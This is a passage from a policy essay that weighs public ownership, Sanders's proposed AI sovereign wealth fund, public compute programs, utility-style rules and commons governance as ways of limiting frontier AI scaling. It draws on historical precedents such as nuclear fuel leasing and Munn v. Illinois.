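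Case-by-case licenses are the only method here that takes into account how dangerous a particular training run is. Approval would depend on how careful a developer is rather than how many chips it owns. Licenses also give officials the most discretion. A company can get one because the president likes its chief executive, and McGarry's fear that officials would punish companies they dislike applies most here. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this danger but cause the queues that Sacks complains about. Licenses don't limit the total amount of scaling, either. If all five developers meet the standard, all five can go ahead at once, and the field may move faster than society can adapt.

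Since a license controls danger and a permit controls quantity, a legislature could require both. A developer would have to satisfy the regulator about its safeguards before it could bid for permits, and the number it could hold would be capped. A company that rented all its chips could bid on the same terms as one that owned a quarter of the world's supply, though the owner would have more money to bid. The legislature would still have to decide how much capabilities research to allow in total, because an auction can't determine that amount.

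## Public shareholding and nationalization

A government can become an owner itself instead of regulating private owners. The most detailed plan for this is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18. It would move half the stock of every large American AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026) presents the fund as Sanders's possible answer to job losses from AI.

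Stock normally gives its holder a claim on profits and a vote, and Sanders wants the public to have both. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Other plans would give the public only the profits, which may be welcome but would not change who decides how far AI is scaled.

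### What the bill would do

The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" covers models whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. Because data centers and chips count, the tax would reach Amazon and Nvidia as well as OpenAI. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI business. Google, for example, could not keep DeepMind and its AI data centers under the same parent company as Google Maps.

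Companies would pay the tax in newly issued stock, giving the Treasury one new share for every existing share. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so an investor who had owned 10% of it would then own 5%.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a company would owe this tax again whenever it issued more shares, even to its own employees, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. That would make raising money by selling shares expensive. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first tax, and the fund and private shareholders each hold half. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center, so it must give the fund another $10 billion of shares. If the company is then worth $110 billion, the fund has $55 billion, the new investors have $10 billion, and the old private shareholders have $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. They would gain only if the data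 center added more than $20 billion to the company's value. The tax could therefore slow scaling before the fund cast any votes, unless companies borrowed the money instead.

Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House drew up. At most four could belong to the same party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and publish a record of their votes every quarter.

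Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and services such as health care and housing. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates the fund at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Sanders expects this money to come from company dividends, though he admits many AI companies make no profit yet. Since the other shareholders would receive as much as the fund, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. That is slightly more than the $670 billion analysts expected the biggest American technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

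The fund could also raise money by selling shares, but it would lose a vote with each share it sold. The bill provides only that no payout "shall require" a sale, although Roll Call reports that the fund cannot sell its shares.

Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of the next Congress, but unfinished bills lapse when the current one ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

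### Half the shares and half the votes

Owning half of a company's stock does not always give the owner half of the votes. Suppose a founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each, while other investors hold 90 shares with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but has 100 of the 190 votes, enough to win any majority vote. If the company gave a public fund 100 new shares with one vote each, the fund would own half of the stock but have only 100 of 290 votes, about 34%.

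The bill avoids this by requiring the company to match every class of stock separately. Here the fund would get 10 ten-vote shares and 90 one-vote shares.

| Holder | Votes before the tax | Votes if the fund gets only one-vote shares | Votes under the bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | 100 (53%) | 100 (34%) | 100 (26%) |
| Other investors | 90 (47%) | 90 (31%) | 90 (24%) |
| Fund | 0 | 100 (34%) | 190 (50%) |

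The founder loses his majority, and the fund holds exactly half the votes, 190 of 380. The fund could therefore block any proposal that needed a majority, and it could pass one with the support of a single small investor.

Matching by class works less well for the special shares that the two leading independent developers use. The founders' special share at Anthropic brings their vote up to 50.1% of the total. If the company issued an identical share to the fund, the founders and the fund could not both have 50.1%. The OpenAI Foundation has a special right to appoint every director, which two holders could not both exercise. The bill has no rule for dividing such rights, so a court might have to decide whether the fund had gained half the control of these companies or very little.

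### From votes to training runs

Shareholders elect directors but don't vote on training runs. The directors choose the chief executive and can limit what he does. The bill therefore instructs the commission to elect as many directors as the fund's shares allow. Sanders promised equal representation on company boards in an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, but the bill doesn't guarantee any particular number of seats.

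Under the bill, nobody could sue the fund's directors for putting public safety ahead of profit. In an ordinary company, a director who cancels a profitable project to protect the public may have to defend that decision against shareholders in court.

The fund might well stop a single company from training a dangerous model. Slowing several companies at once would be harder. A common owner has good reason to want this, because someone who owns half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic gains little when one overtakes the other, and so has less reason to race than the founders of either. But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates competing companies' conduct, or has that effect. The fund would probably break this rule if it made OpenAI wait six months and then made Anthropic wait too, but if it stopped only OpenAI, Anthropic would go ahead.

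Congress could drop the rule, which exists to stop the fund from running the industry as a cartel. Congress could also order all the companies to wait, but it would not need their shares to do that.

### Smaller stakes and full nationalization

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed its own version of the idea, a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, according to the Associated Press. By July it had reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and describes the stake as a donation, so taxpayers would pay nothing.

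In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke describe a broader plan by Altman in which six companies would each contribute 5% of its shares, together worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while their price rose 10% annually, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have no shares left. Hill and Menke consider this far too little and think even Sanders's fund would not meet the government's growing needs.

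A 5% stake would rarely decide a vote, however much money it raised. Sanders told the Associated Press that sympathetic executives may hope to "buy off the public" this way. Kalash doesn't share Sanders's wish for control, but in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) he sees the same temptation, since a small slice of equity may cost a company less than antitrust action or punitive regulation.

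The US government already owns stakes in many different companies. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* lists a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, for which the government agreed to pay up to $8.9 billion. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Intel deal came without a board seat. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government has a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions no matter how little stock it owns.

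Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions proposals for nonvoting shares that would pay citizens part of the profits from AI, and for golden shares that would let governments intervene when public safety was at risk.

| Arrangement | Share of the profits | Say over scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donated stake of 5% | 5% | Almost none |
| Nonvoting shares | In proportion to the stake | None |
| Golden share | None needed | A veto over whatever decisions it lists |
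| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes, and whatever board seats they bring |
| Full nationalization | 100% | Complete, on paper |

A government could therefore get a say over scaling without taking half the profits. A golden share that covered training runs would work much like a license, except that the government would have to negotiate or impose it company by company.

Full nationalization would remove the private shareholders. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) addresses scaling more directly, arguing that nationalized labs could cooperate instead of competing to impress investors with ever larger models, and that the public could limit training according to its costs and benefits.

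Nationalization would end the race between American labs, though not the one with foreign labs. But the condition in the essay's title, a crash, creates a timing problem. If investors deserted OpenAI and Anthropic, the government could buy them cheaply, but the companies would also have much less money for scaling. The public would therefore gain the power to slow them down only after they had already slowed. That power would come too late if a dangerous model were built before the crash.

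### The dispute on the left

Socialists disagree about whether the government should own AI. Ben Burgis and Dustin Guastella both want nationalization. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guastella argues that the public should own AI companies because they built their models from humanity's collective work. He also expects taxpayers to bail out the industry and wants them to get the companies in return. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict that their products will destroy countless livelihoods can hardly complain that partial nationalization is unfair.

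The argument from collective work, like Furendal's point about the digital commons, supports a claim to payment better than it supports a right to decide. Supporters of the fund seem to recognize this. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) lists compensation for training data and the power to steer companies as separate reasons for the bill. The second reason depends on AI's effects on other people, so it would be just as strong if companies had written all their training data themselves.

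Cecilia Rikap objects that ownership is not control. Jacobin's July 2026 essay *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* also reports her warning about a "nationalist trap", since people all over the world supplied the data but only Americans would own the result. Sanders's bill is open to this objection because its payments go to Americans, although its findings declare that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity". Rikap wants international democratic control and new public institutions instead.

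The July essay agrees with Rikap about control and asks who would make the decisions, and how. It argues that the people whose lives AI is changing should decide, above all workers whose jobs it threatens, rather than executives or elected officials. This argument gives workers a strong claim over how their employer introduces AI. Their claim over scaling is weaker, because a model that could escape its developer's control endangers retired people as much as workers whose jobs are at risk.

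Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that AI is a weapon for cheapening labor no matter who owns it. A state-owned lab could sell the same software to the same employers. But if the worry is that AI will become too capable, it matters a great deal whether the new owner would train the next model.

Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) doubts that a large public stake would work well while the very rich have so much political power. It suggests purpose trusts, which would run companies for various public purposes rather than for investors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already resembles such a trust a little, though it shares power with the founders. Many trusts would protect against a single bad owner, but any one of them could still scale AI recklessly while the others held back.

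### A government that profits from scaling

Owning half the stock might make a government keener on scaling. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so the Treasury now gets about 21 cents of each extra dollar that an AI company earns. If the fund also owned half of the remaining 79 cents, the public share would rise to about 60 cents. Voters would have a direct interest too. If the commission refused several new models and share prices fell by half, the yearly payment would fall from about $1,000 to $500. Voters would notice that loss more easily than any disaster the refusals had prevented.

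Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. He points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and may sue them. President Trump has said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and has also promised never to stifle AI's growth.

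Unlike private shareholders, a government that owns shares has to pay unemployment benefits, rebuild after disasters and face voters. It therefore bears more of the harm from scaling AI than a private owner does, which is what Demsetz wanted property to achieve. But the US government has little reason to count harm to foreigners, and its officials may leave office before the harm occurs.

Kalash would reduce the conflict of interest by putting the shares in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. He would limit or suspend its votes and preferably give it no board seats. That might make the government a fairer regulator, but it would also remove the power to say no that Sanders wants. A golden share avoids more of the problem, because it would give the government a veto but no dividend.

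### Concentrated power

Others worry more about the government's power than its greed. Francis reports in *Bernie's AI Fix* that David Sacks, the former White House adviser who opposed an AI agency, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (2026) also warns of surveillance, and argues that rival companies would coordinate if they had the same public owner.

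Even partial public ownership could have this effect. With several government-backed directors on its board, Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse the Defense Department.

Sanders's bill has some protections against this. Commissioners may not own shares in AI companies, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit on removing the sole head of a consumer agency, so this limit might not survive in court. One party could also control every list of candidates, because the minority has only a right to be consulted. The ban on owning shares doesn't cover the president, who appoints the commissioners. CBS News reports that Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock, which the White House says outside institutions manage for him.

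A defender of the fund could answer that power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies, and that owning half of a company gives less control than owning all of it. Private directors would still sit on the board and could object publicly. This is a reasonable defense of partial ownership, but not of full nationalization, under which nobody outside the government would have a frontier model to check the government's claims.

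### The constitutional question

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, as Goble points out in *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*. Sanders's bill offers no compensation. If the courts required full payment for $7 trillion of stock, the fund would cost about as much as it was worth.

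The bill tries to avoid this by calling the transfer a tax. Congress may tax companies without compensating them, and the company issues new shares, so no investor has to give up any. Calling the transfer a tax may not be enough, however. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins that it required growers to set aside. A company forced to surrender stock could argue that its case is similar.

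Opponents could also attack it as a tax. The Constitution requires "direct" taxes to be divided among the states by population, which would make no sense for a tax on companies that cluster in California. The bill therefore describes the levy as an excise on AI activity, which doesn't have to be divided that way. But a company would owe half its stock no matter how much it did with AI that year, so a court might see the levy as a tax on ownership instead. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court avoided ruling on taxes of that kind.

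Congress can acquire stock more safely by buying it, as in the Intel deal, or by asking for it in return for a subsidy or access to public land. Even then, it needs to authorize the purchase clearly. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that analysts consider the legal authority behind many existing deals untested.

### When the government owned the nuclear fuel

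The United States once kept the essential material for nuclear technology in public ownership while private companies used it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all the country's fissionable material. This was mainly plutonium and uranium enriched enough for reactors or bombs, which later law called "special nuclear material". Contractors such as General Electric ran government plants, but no company could own the material or a reactor that produced it in quantity.

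In 1954 Congress let licensed companies own reactors, but the government kept title to the fuel. When Commonwealth Edison opened its Dresden plant near Chicago in 1960, the utility owned the reactor and leased the uranium inside it. Utilities paid an annual charge on the fuel they held, like interest, and paid for what they used up. The government also bought the plutonium their reactors made.

This arrangement gave the Commission control over who received the material, how much they got and what they could do with it. A utility could not sell spare uranium to a foreign buyer because it didn't own the uranium. Owning the fuel didn't ensure that a reactor was safe, and the Commission controlled a reactor's design and operation through the license. It also owned the only American plants that could enrich uranium on a large scale, so a company without its approval had no other large-scale supplier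 in the country.

Public ownership of the fuel ended largely because the industry was growing. Utilities were planning many more reactors, and the government would have had to finance an enormous stock of uranium for them. Officials and companies also wanted nuclear power to compete on commercial terms, and they believed that licensing could protect the public without the government owning the fuel. On August 26, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which allowed private ownership and phased out the leases for power reactors. Utilities could now own their fuel, but they still needed a license to possess it, which the government could refuse.

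So the government gave up ownership but kept most of its control. That counts against the idea that the public must own AI companies, or their chips, before it can limit scaling. It also shows how much easier control is when there is only one supplier. The government kept the country's enrichment business until privatizing it in 1998, whereas private companies design and make AI chips.

Public ownership also did not make the government cautious. While it held title to all this material, its nuclear arsenal grew from nine weapons in 1946 to more than 29,000 in 1964. The Commission also had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, a conflict similar to the one DeHaven fears in AI. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a separate agency.

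The government acquired its nuclear monopoly cheaply because it had already paid for nearly all the material during the war. A president who wanted to lease AI chips to developers on similar terms would first have to buy millions of them from Google, Microsoft and other owners, or start with chips that nobody has bought yet.

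## Public computing centers, utility rules and commons

Several governments are buying or subsidizing AI chips, though in the thousands rather than the millions. Such programs are one alternative to letting owners rent compute to whomever they like. A legislature could instead leave the machines in private hands and require the owners to serve everyone on fair terms, as railroads must. Or the users of a shared pool of machines could set its rules themselves. Supporters of all these arrangements mainly want more people to have access to compute, an aim that sometimes conflicts with limiting how far AI is scaled.

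### Public compute today

The main American program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR coordinates machines owned by others. Federal agencies, universities and private partners contribute computing time and other resources, and researchers apply for a share. According to GovExec (2026), the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that it has served about 900 research teams and educators. A new operations center will receive $35 million over five years for a national portal, training and coordination rather than a large stock of chips.

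EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, owns supercomputers. The fastest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. It ranks fifth in the world in EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), although the ranking leaves out most private AI clusters. EuroHPC allots 35% to 50% of the time on its machines, depending on their class, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, and the host countries allot the rest.

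Businesses apply through 19 "AI Factories", which combine supercomputer time with technical help. They can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share, and small AI companies pay nothing, according to the ADR Association (2025). On a machine where EuroHPC controls half the time, that is 15% of the total. A newcomer can get 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) within two working days. Reviewers assess the largest requests, which may reach 2.4 million GPU-hours, according to IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025).

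Britain's AI Research Resource works similarly, with most of its capacity in a government-funded machine at the University of Bristol. The government plans to spend more than £1 billion to expand the program about twentyfold by 2030. In India, the IndiaAI Mission, which has a five-year budget of about $1.2 billion, instead pays part of the price when approved users rent chips from private cloud companies. California's frontier AI law set up a consortium to design a public cluster called CalCompute and report by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to fund the cluster.

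| Program | Approximate capacity | Who owns the machines | Who allots their use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR | 3,800 H100-equivalents | Agencies, universities and companies | The National Science Foundation and its partners |
| JUPITER (EuroHPC) | 24,000 chips | EuroHPC and its German partners | EuroHPC and Germany |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,400 chips in Bristol, plus a smaller machine in Cambridge | Public bodies and universities | The government and its research funding agency |
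| IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 chips in late 2025 | Private cloud companies | The mission, for subsidized use |
| CalCompute | None yet | Probably the University of California | Not yet settled |

The figure for NAIRR is the least certain. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, attributes an estimate of 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, to the National Science Foundation. The post doesn't specify whether these are 16-bit operations. If they are, the figure equals the peak performance of about 3,800 H100s.

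For comparison, SpaceX's Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than twelve times as many as JUPITER has chips. The gap is even wider for a single user. Suppose a company gets EuroHPC's largest allotment, and each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. The company can then perform

2.4 × 10<sup>6</sup> hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

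This is about a third of the EU AI Act's threshold and less than 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. On the same assumption, matching Grok 4 would occupy all of JUPITER for about 20 months.

India has been more generous, granting the startup Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months in 2025. These could have supplied about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if Sarvam had used them all for one model. So a public program can already help a newcomer pass the European threshold, though not yet reach the frontier.

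The people who allocate public compute can refuse any application, so in that sense they can veto larger training runs. But they mostly judge applications on scientific or commercial merit and the applicant's eligibility. The shortage of chips limits the size of training runs far more than these reviews do.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU wants to build AI gigafactories, which are public-private computing centers large enough for frontier models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) expects frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories have. Three to four times JUPITER's 24,000 chips would be 72,000 to 96,000 chips. With 96,000 chips as fast as those in the last calculation, a gigafactory could match Grok 4's training compute in about five months.

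Industry would lead these centers. The EU would pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries would pay at least as much as the EU. A consortium, usually of companies and investors, would pay the rest and the cost of running the center. In return for its money, EuroHPC would own a proportionate share of the equipment for at least five years, or the EU would buy computing time in advance. Either way, the EU and the countries would each receive computing time in proportion to what they paid. EuroHPC lets each country decide how to use its share of the time.

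El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* puts the EU's contribution at up to €1 billion for each larger site. If that is 17% of the equipment cost, the equipment for one site costs about €5.9 billion. The EU hopes for seven gigafactories and a total investment of about €30 billion over several years. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

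None of the seven AI gigafactories exists yet. Bidders have until December 2026 for the larger sites and until February 4, 2027 for the medium-sized ones (ECO, *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026). The call allows 18 months between selection and opening (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so the first is unlikely to run before the second half of 2028. The EU has committed only about €1 billion so far, and the chips will still be American (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026).

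A public body will oversee each gigafactory, and the consortium needs its prior approval for three kinds of decision: access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns, major changes in the center's finances or control, and significant changes in its strategic purpose. None of these covers the size of a training run, and the regulation otherwise protects the consortium's "management and operational autonomy". The consortium could therefore train a much larger model on its own two-thirds of the machines without seeking approval. The EU and the countries could refuse to lend their third of the machines, which would slow the run but not stop it.

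Two of the scheme's features encourage scaling. The regulation lets the EU give free computing time to projects that develop open frontier models, which it wants to make widely available. The tender also reportedly requires gigafactories to split their compute equally between training and running models, although industry experts put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays this from another outlet's unnamed sources, who also doubt that many European companies want to train their own models. If they are right, the one rule about training would lead to more training than customers want.

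### Owners who must serve everyone

Utility rules leave the data centers with Google, Microsoft and the other private owners but take away their freedom to choose customers and prices. American law has an old precedent for such rules. In 1871 Illinois capped what grain elevators could charge for storage. Grain from much of the Midwest passed through Chicago, where nine firms owned the elevators and agreed on prices among themselves. Ira Munn and George Scott, who ran one of the elevators, argued that the law took their property without due process.

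The Supreme Court rejected their argument in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite quoted the seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale, who had written that some private property is "affected with a public interest". Waite reasoned that someone who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest grants the public a say in that use. The owner may end that use, but must accept regulation until then. Justice Stephen Field dissented, warning that this reasoning would let a legislature control any business.

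Later courts tried to limit which businesses counted as "affected with a public interest" to a short list, such as railroads and inns. The Supreme Court abandoned this in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about the price of milk, and held that a state may regulate any business if it has an adequate reason and its rules are neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. So Field's prediction was largely correct, and the owner of a data center can't defeat regulation just by showing that its business isn't on the old list.

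In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) apply this tradition to AI. They divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and the products built on them, and find some of these layers highly concentrated. A company that is powerful in one layer can use its position to favor itself in the next. In an earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) warn that such concentration can also harm users and threaten national security.

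One remedy is a duty not to discriminate. A cloud company that rented chips to one AI lab for $2 an hour and to a startup for $3 would have to justify the difference, for example by showing that the lab had ordered far more. Another is structural separation, which forbids a company to own businesses in two layers. In 1906 Congress banned railroads from hauling most goods they had produced themselves, to stop those that owned coal mines from squeezing out other mines. A similar rule for AI would make Google choose between its cloud business and DeepMind.

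Separation matters because a duty to serve customers fairly doesn't cover what an owner does with its own machines. DeepMind is part of Google, not an ordinary customer, so without separation Google could obey a nondiscrimination rule and still reserve a million chips for DeepMind's next model.

These rules would greatly help startups that have to rent from a competitor. They would also create a problem for people who worry about scaling, because a company that must serve everyone can't refuse a customer. American railroads have run into this with chlorine, which can kill people for miles around if a tank car leaks. Union Pacific tried to avoid carrying it on some long routes through cities, but in 2009 federal regulators ruled that the railroad had to quote a price. A strict duty to serve would likewise require Amazon to rent chips to a customer even if it thought the customer's training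 run was reckless.

Utility regulation can also encourage companies to build too much. Regulators often set a utility's prices so that it earns a fixed return on what it has invested. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that if this return is higher than the cost of raising money, the utility gains by investing more than it needs to. Suppose a regulator allowed a 10% return on data centers and investors asked for only 8%. Each additional $10 billion data center would then earn its owner an extra $200 million a year. Such regulation could speed up scaling even if the regulator only wanted to make compute cheaper.

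### Users who make their own rules

In a commons, the users of a resource decide together how much each may take. The biologist Garrett Hardin doubted in 1968 that this could last. He imagined a pasture open to all, where a herder who adds a cow gets all its milk but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so every herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, argued in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that Hardin had described a pasture without rules, whereas many real communities had managed their pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, villagers could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. They could easily check whether their neighbors followed this rule, and it limited the herd to what the valley's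 hay could support.

Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting commons tend to share. The table applies them to an imaginary cluster of 10,000 chips that 50 universities own together.

| Ostrom's principle | What it would mean for the cluster |
| --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which chips belong to the pool and which universities may use them |
| Rules that fit local conditions | A university's computing time depends partly on what it contributes |
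| Collective choice | The users can change the rules |
| Monitoring | Someone who answers to the users checks who runs what |
| Graduated sanctions | A first offense brings a warning, a fifth brings expulsion |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A committee of users rules on complaints within days |
| Recognition by the state | The government lets the universities govern themselves |
| Nested organization | Departments, universities and the whole group each decide what concerns them |

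Ownership matters less here than in the other arrangements, because the universities could instead rent the chips or borrow them from a government. The users allocate the computing time, and together they could refuse a larger training run.

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses these principles to classify existing AI projects. He uses a 40-cell grid to show which of Ostrom's eight functions each institution performs for each of five things that people can hold in common (data, compute, models, knowledge and energy). For example, a cooperative whose members pool their medical records does well on collective choice over data but usually has no compute.

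Garrido-Merchán places both NAIRR and EuroHPC well short of self-government by users. He rates public compute highly for monitoring, because computing time is easy to measure, and he considers EuroHPC the clearest case of nested organization. But administrators decide who is eligible and how much time each project gets. NAIRR's new operations center will have a user forum and ways to give feedback, so researchers will be able to advise administrators but not outvote them. Garrido-Merchán's ratings are his own judgments from the published literature, and he calls them a map rather than a measurement. His low rating for self-government is hard to dispute, though, because the programs' own rules leave the decisions to officials and reviewers.

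He also argues that a commons in only one layer is fragile. If universities share chips but a company owns the model they train, the company gains most of the power. His best example of a broader commons is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer and released in 2022. They trained it on about 366 billion tokens, so the training took roughly 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a thousandth of Grok 4's.

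Törbel's farmers limited their herds because too many cows would have ruined the grass they all needed. Too much training doesn't wear out a computing cluster in the same way. Self-government protects users from one another, so it would help the universities stop one member from hogging the chips. But the danger from a very capable model would fall mostly on outsiders. The fisherman in Chile would have no vote in a commons of 50 universities either.

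### More access, more scaling

Few organizations can train a frontier model so far, and wider access to compute would increase their number. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of five developers wrongly went ahead with a dangerous model was 9.6%. With 20 such developers, it would be 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. This applies only if the newcomers can train such a model, so seven gigafactories might add a lot to the danger, but NAIRR's small allotments add almost nothing.

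More competition may also make existing AI companies hurry. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman, one of the main advocates of utility rules, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the American giants with a model that matched theirs for a fraction of the resources. He writes that this intensified the AI arms race. This is only one episode, but it suggests that breaking the hold of a few companies can make them race harder.

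Sharing out a fixed number of chips would shrink the largest possible training run. If one developer has a million chips and must divide them equally with nine others, nobody has more than 100,000 until somebody buys more or several of them combine their chips. But most public programs don't share out existing chips. EuroHPC describes the public money in gigafactories as an "anchor customer" that should attract over €20 billion of private investment. If it does, Europe will have more compute for scaling than it would have without the program.

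In an interview with Mother Jones about public AI, B Cavello, director of emerging technologies at the Aspen Institute, argued for open-source AI that anyone can use and adapt, on infrastructure the public can rely on. Cavello would rather spread these capabilities than buy stakes in large AI companies, and worries that relying on stakes means giving up on other regulation and letting the companies set the direction. The stakes may also be worth little if the companies do badly.

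Cavello wants AI to become more like electricity, a dependable utility that has to connect everyone, while people can still own batteries and generators. A public system would also protect users if a company suddenly withdrew its model. Cavello's idea of accountability includes a public say in which capabilities people build, as well as rules against harm. A public center could decide to work on translation for languages with few speakers and leave the race to superintelligence to others.

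This is a good answer to the objection that public AI must copy the companies. Most of what people want from a library, a clinic or a town hall doesn't need the largest model in the world. Public compute can also help make AI safer. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project that uses NAIRR resources to let researchers study what happens inside large language models. A regulator who could draw on such work would depend less on what developers chose to reveal.

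Advocates of public AI could also argue that a government will hesitate to stop a company whose models run its hospitals and tax offices. If those offices could switch to a public model, an order to halt the company's next training run would harm the public less, and officials might be more willing to give one. This seems right to me, but a public model would only make a limit easier to impose, and OpenAI could keep scaling even if Cavello's libraries ran excellent small models.

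Cavello's most concrete proposal would take some compute away from the companies. Every data center would have to set aside 20% of its capacity for publicly accessible AI. For a developer that had been using a whole data center, this would leave 80%. If the developer's capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, it would be back where it started after

ln(1/0.8) ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 0.19 years,

or about ten weeks. The public would gain an enormous amount of compute, far more than NAIRR has now, but the largest training runs would arrive only slightly later. If some of the public's 20% went to research that made AI more capable, and the researchers published it, the developer might lose less than ten weeks.

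### Rules that would limit scaling

The simplest limit a public computing center could set is a condition on each allotment that bars the user from training a model beyond a set number of FLOP without permission. The FLOP count would have to include all of the model's earlier training. Otherwise a startup could download an open model that had taken 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, train it further with EuroHPC's largest allotment, and report only the 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP it had added. The count would also have to include a project's use of other centers, in case developers managed to spread one training run across several.

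For gigafactories, the EU could add large training runs to the three kinds of decision that need prior approval. The requirement would have to cover the consortium's own two-thirds of the machines as well as the public third. Someone on the public body would also have to be willing to refuse, even though its member countries would have joined the scheme to get more AI. A company the EU turned away could still rent from CoreWeave, unless the law set the same limit for private data centers.

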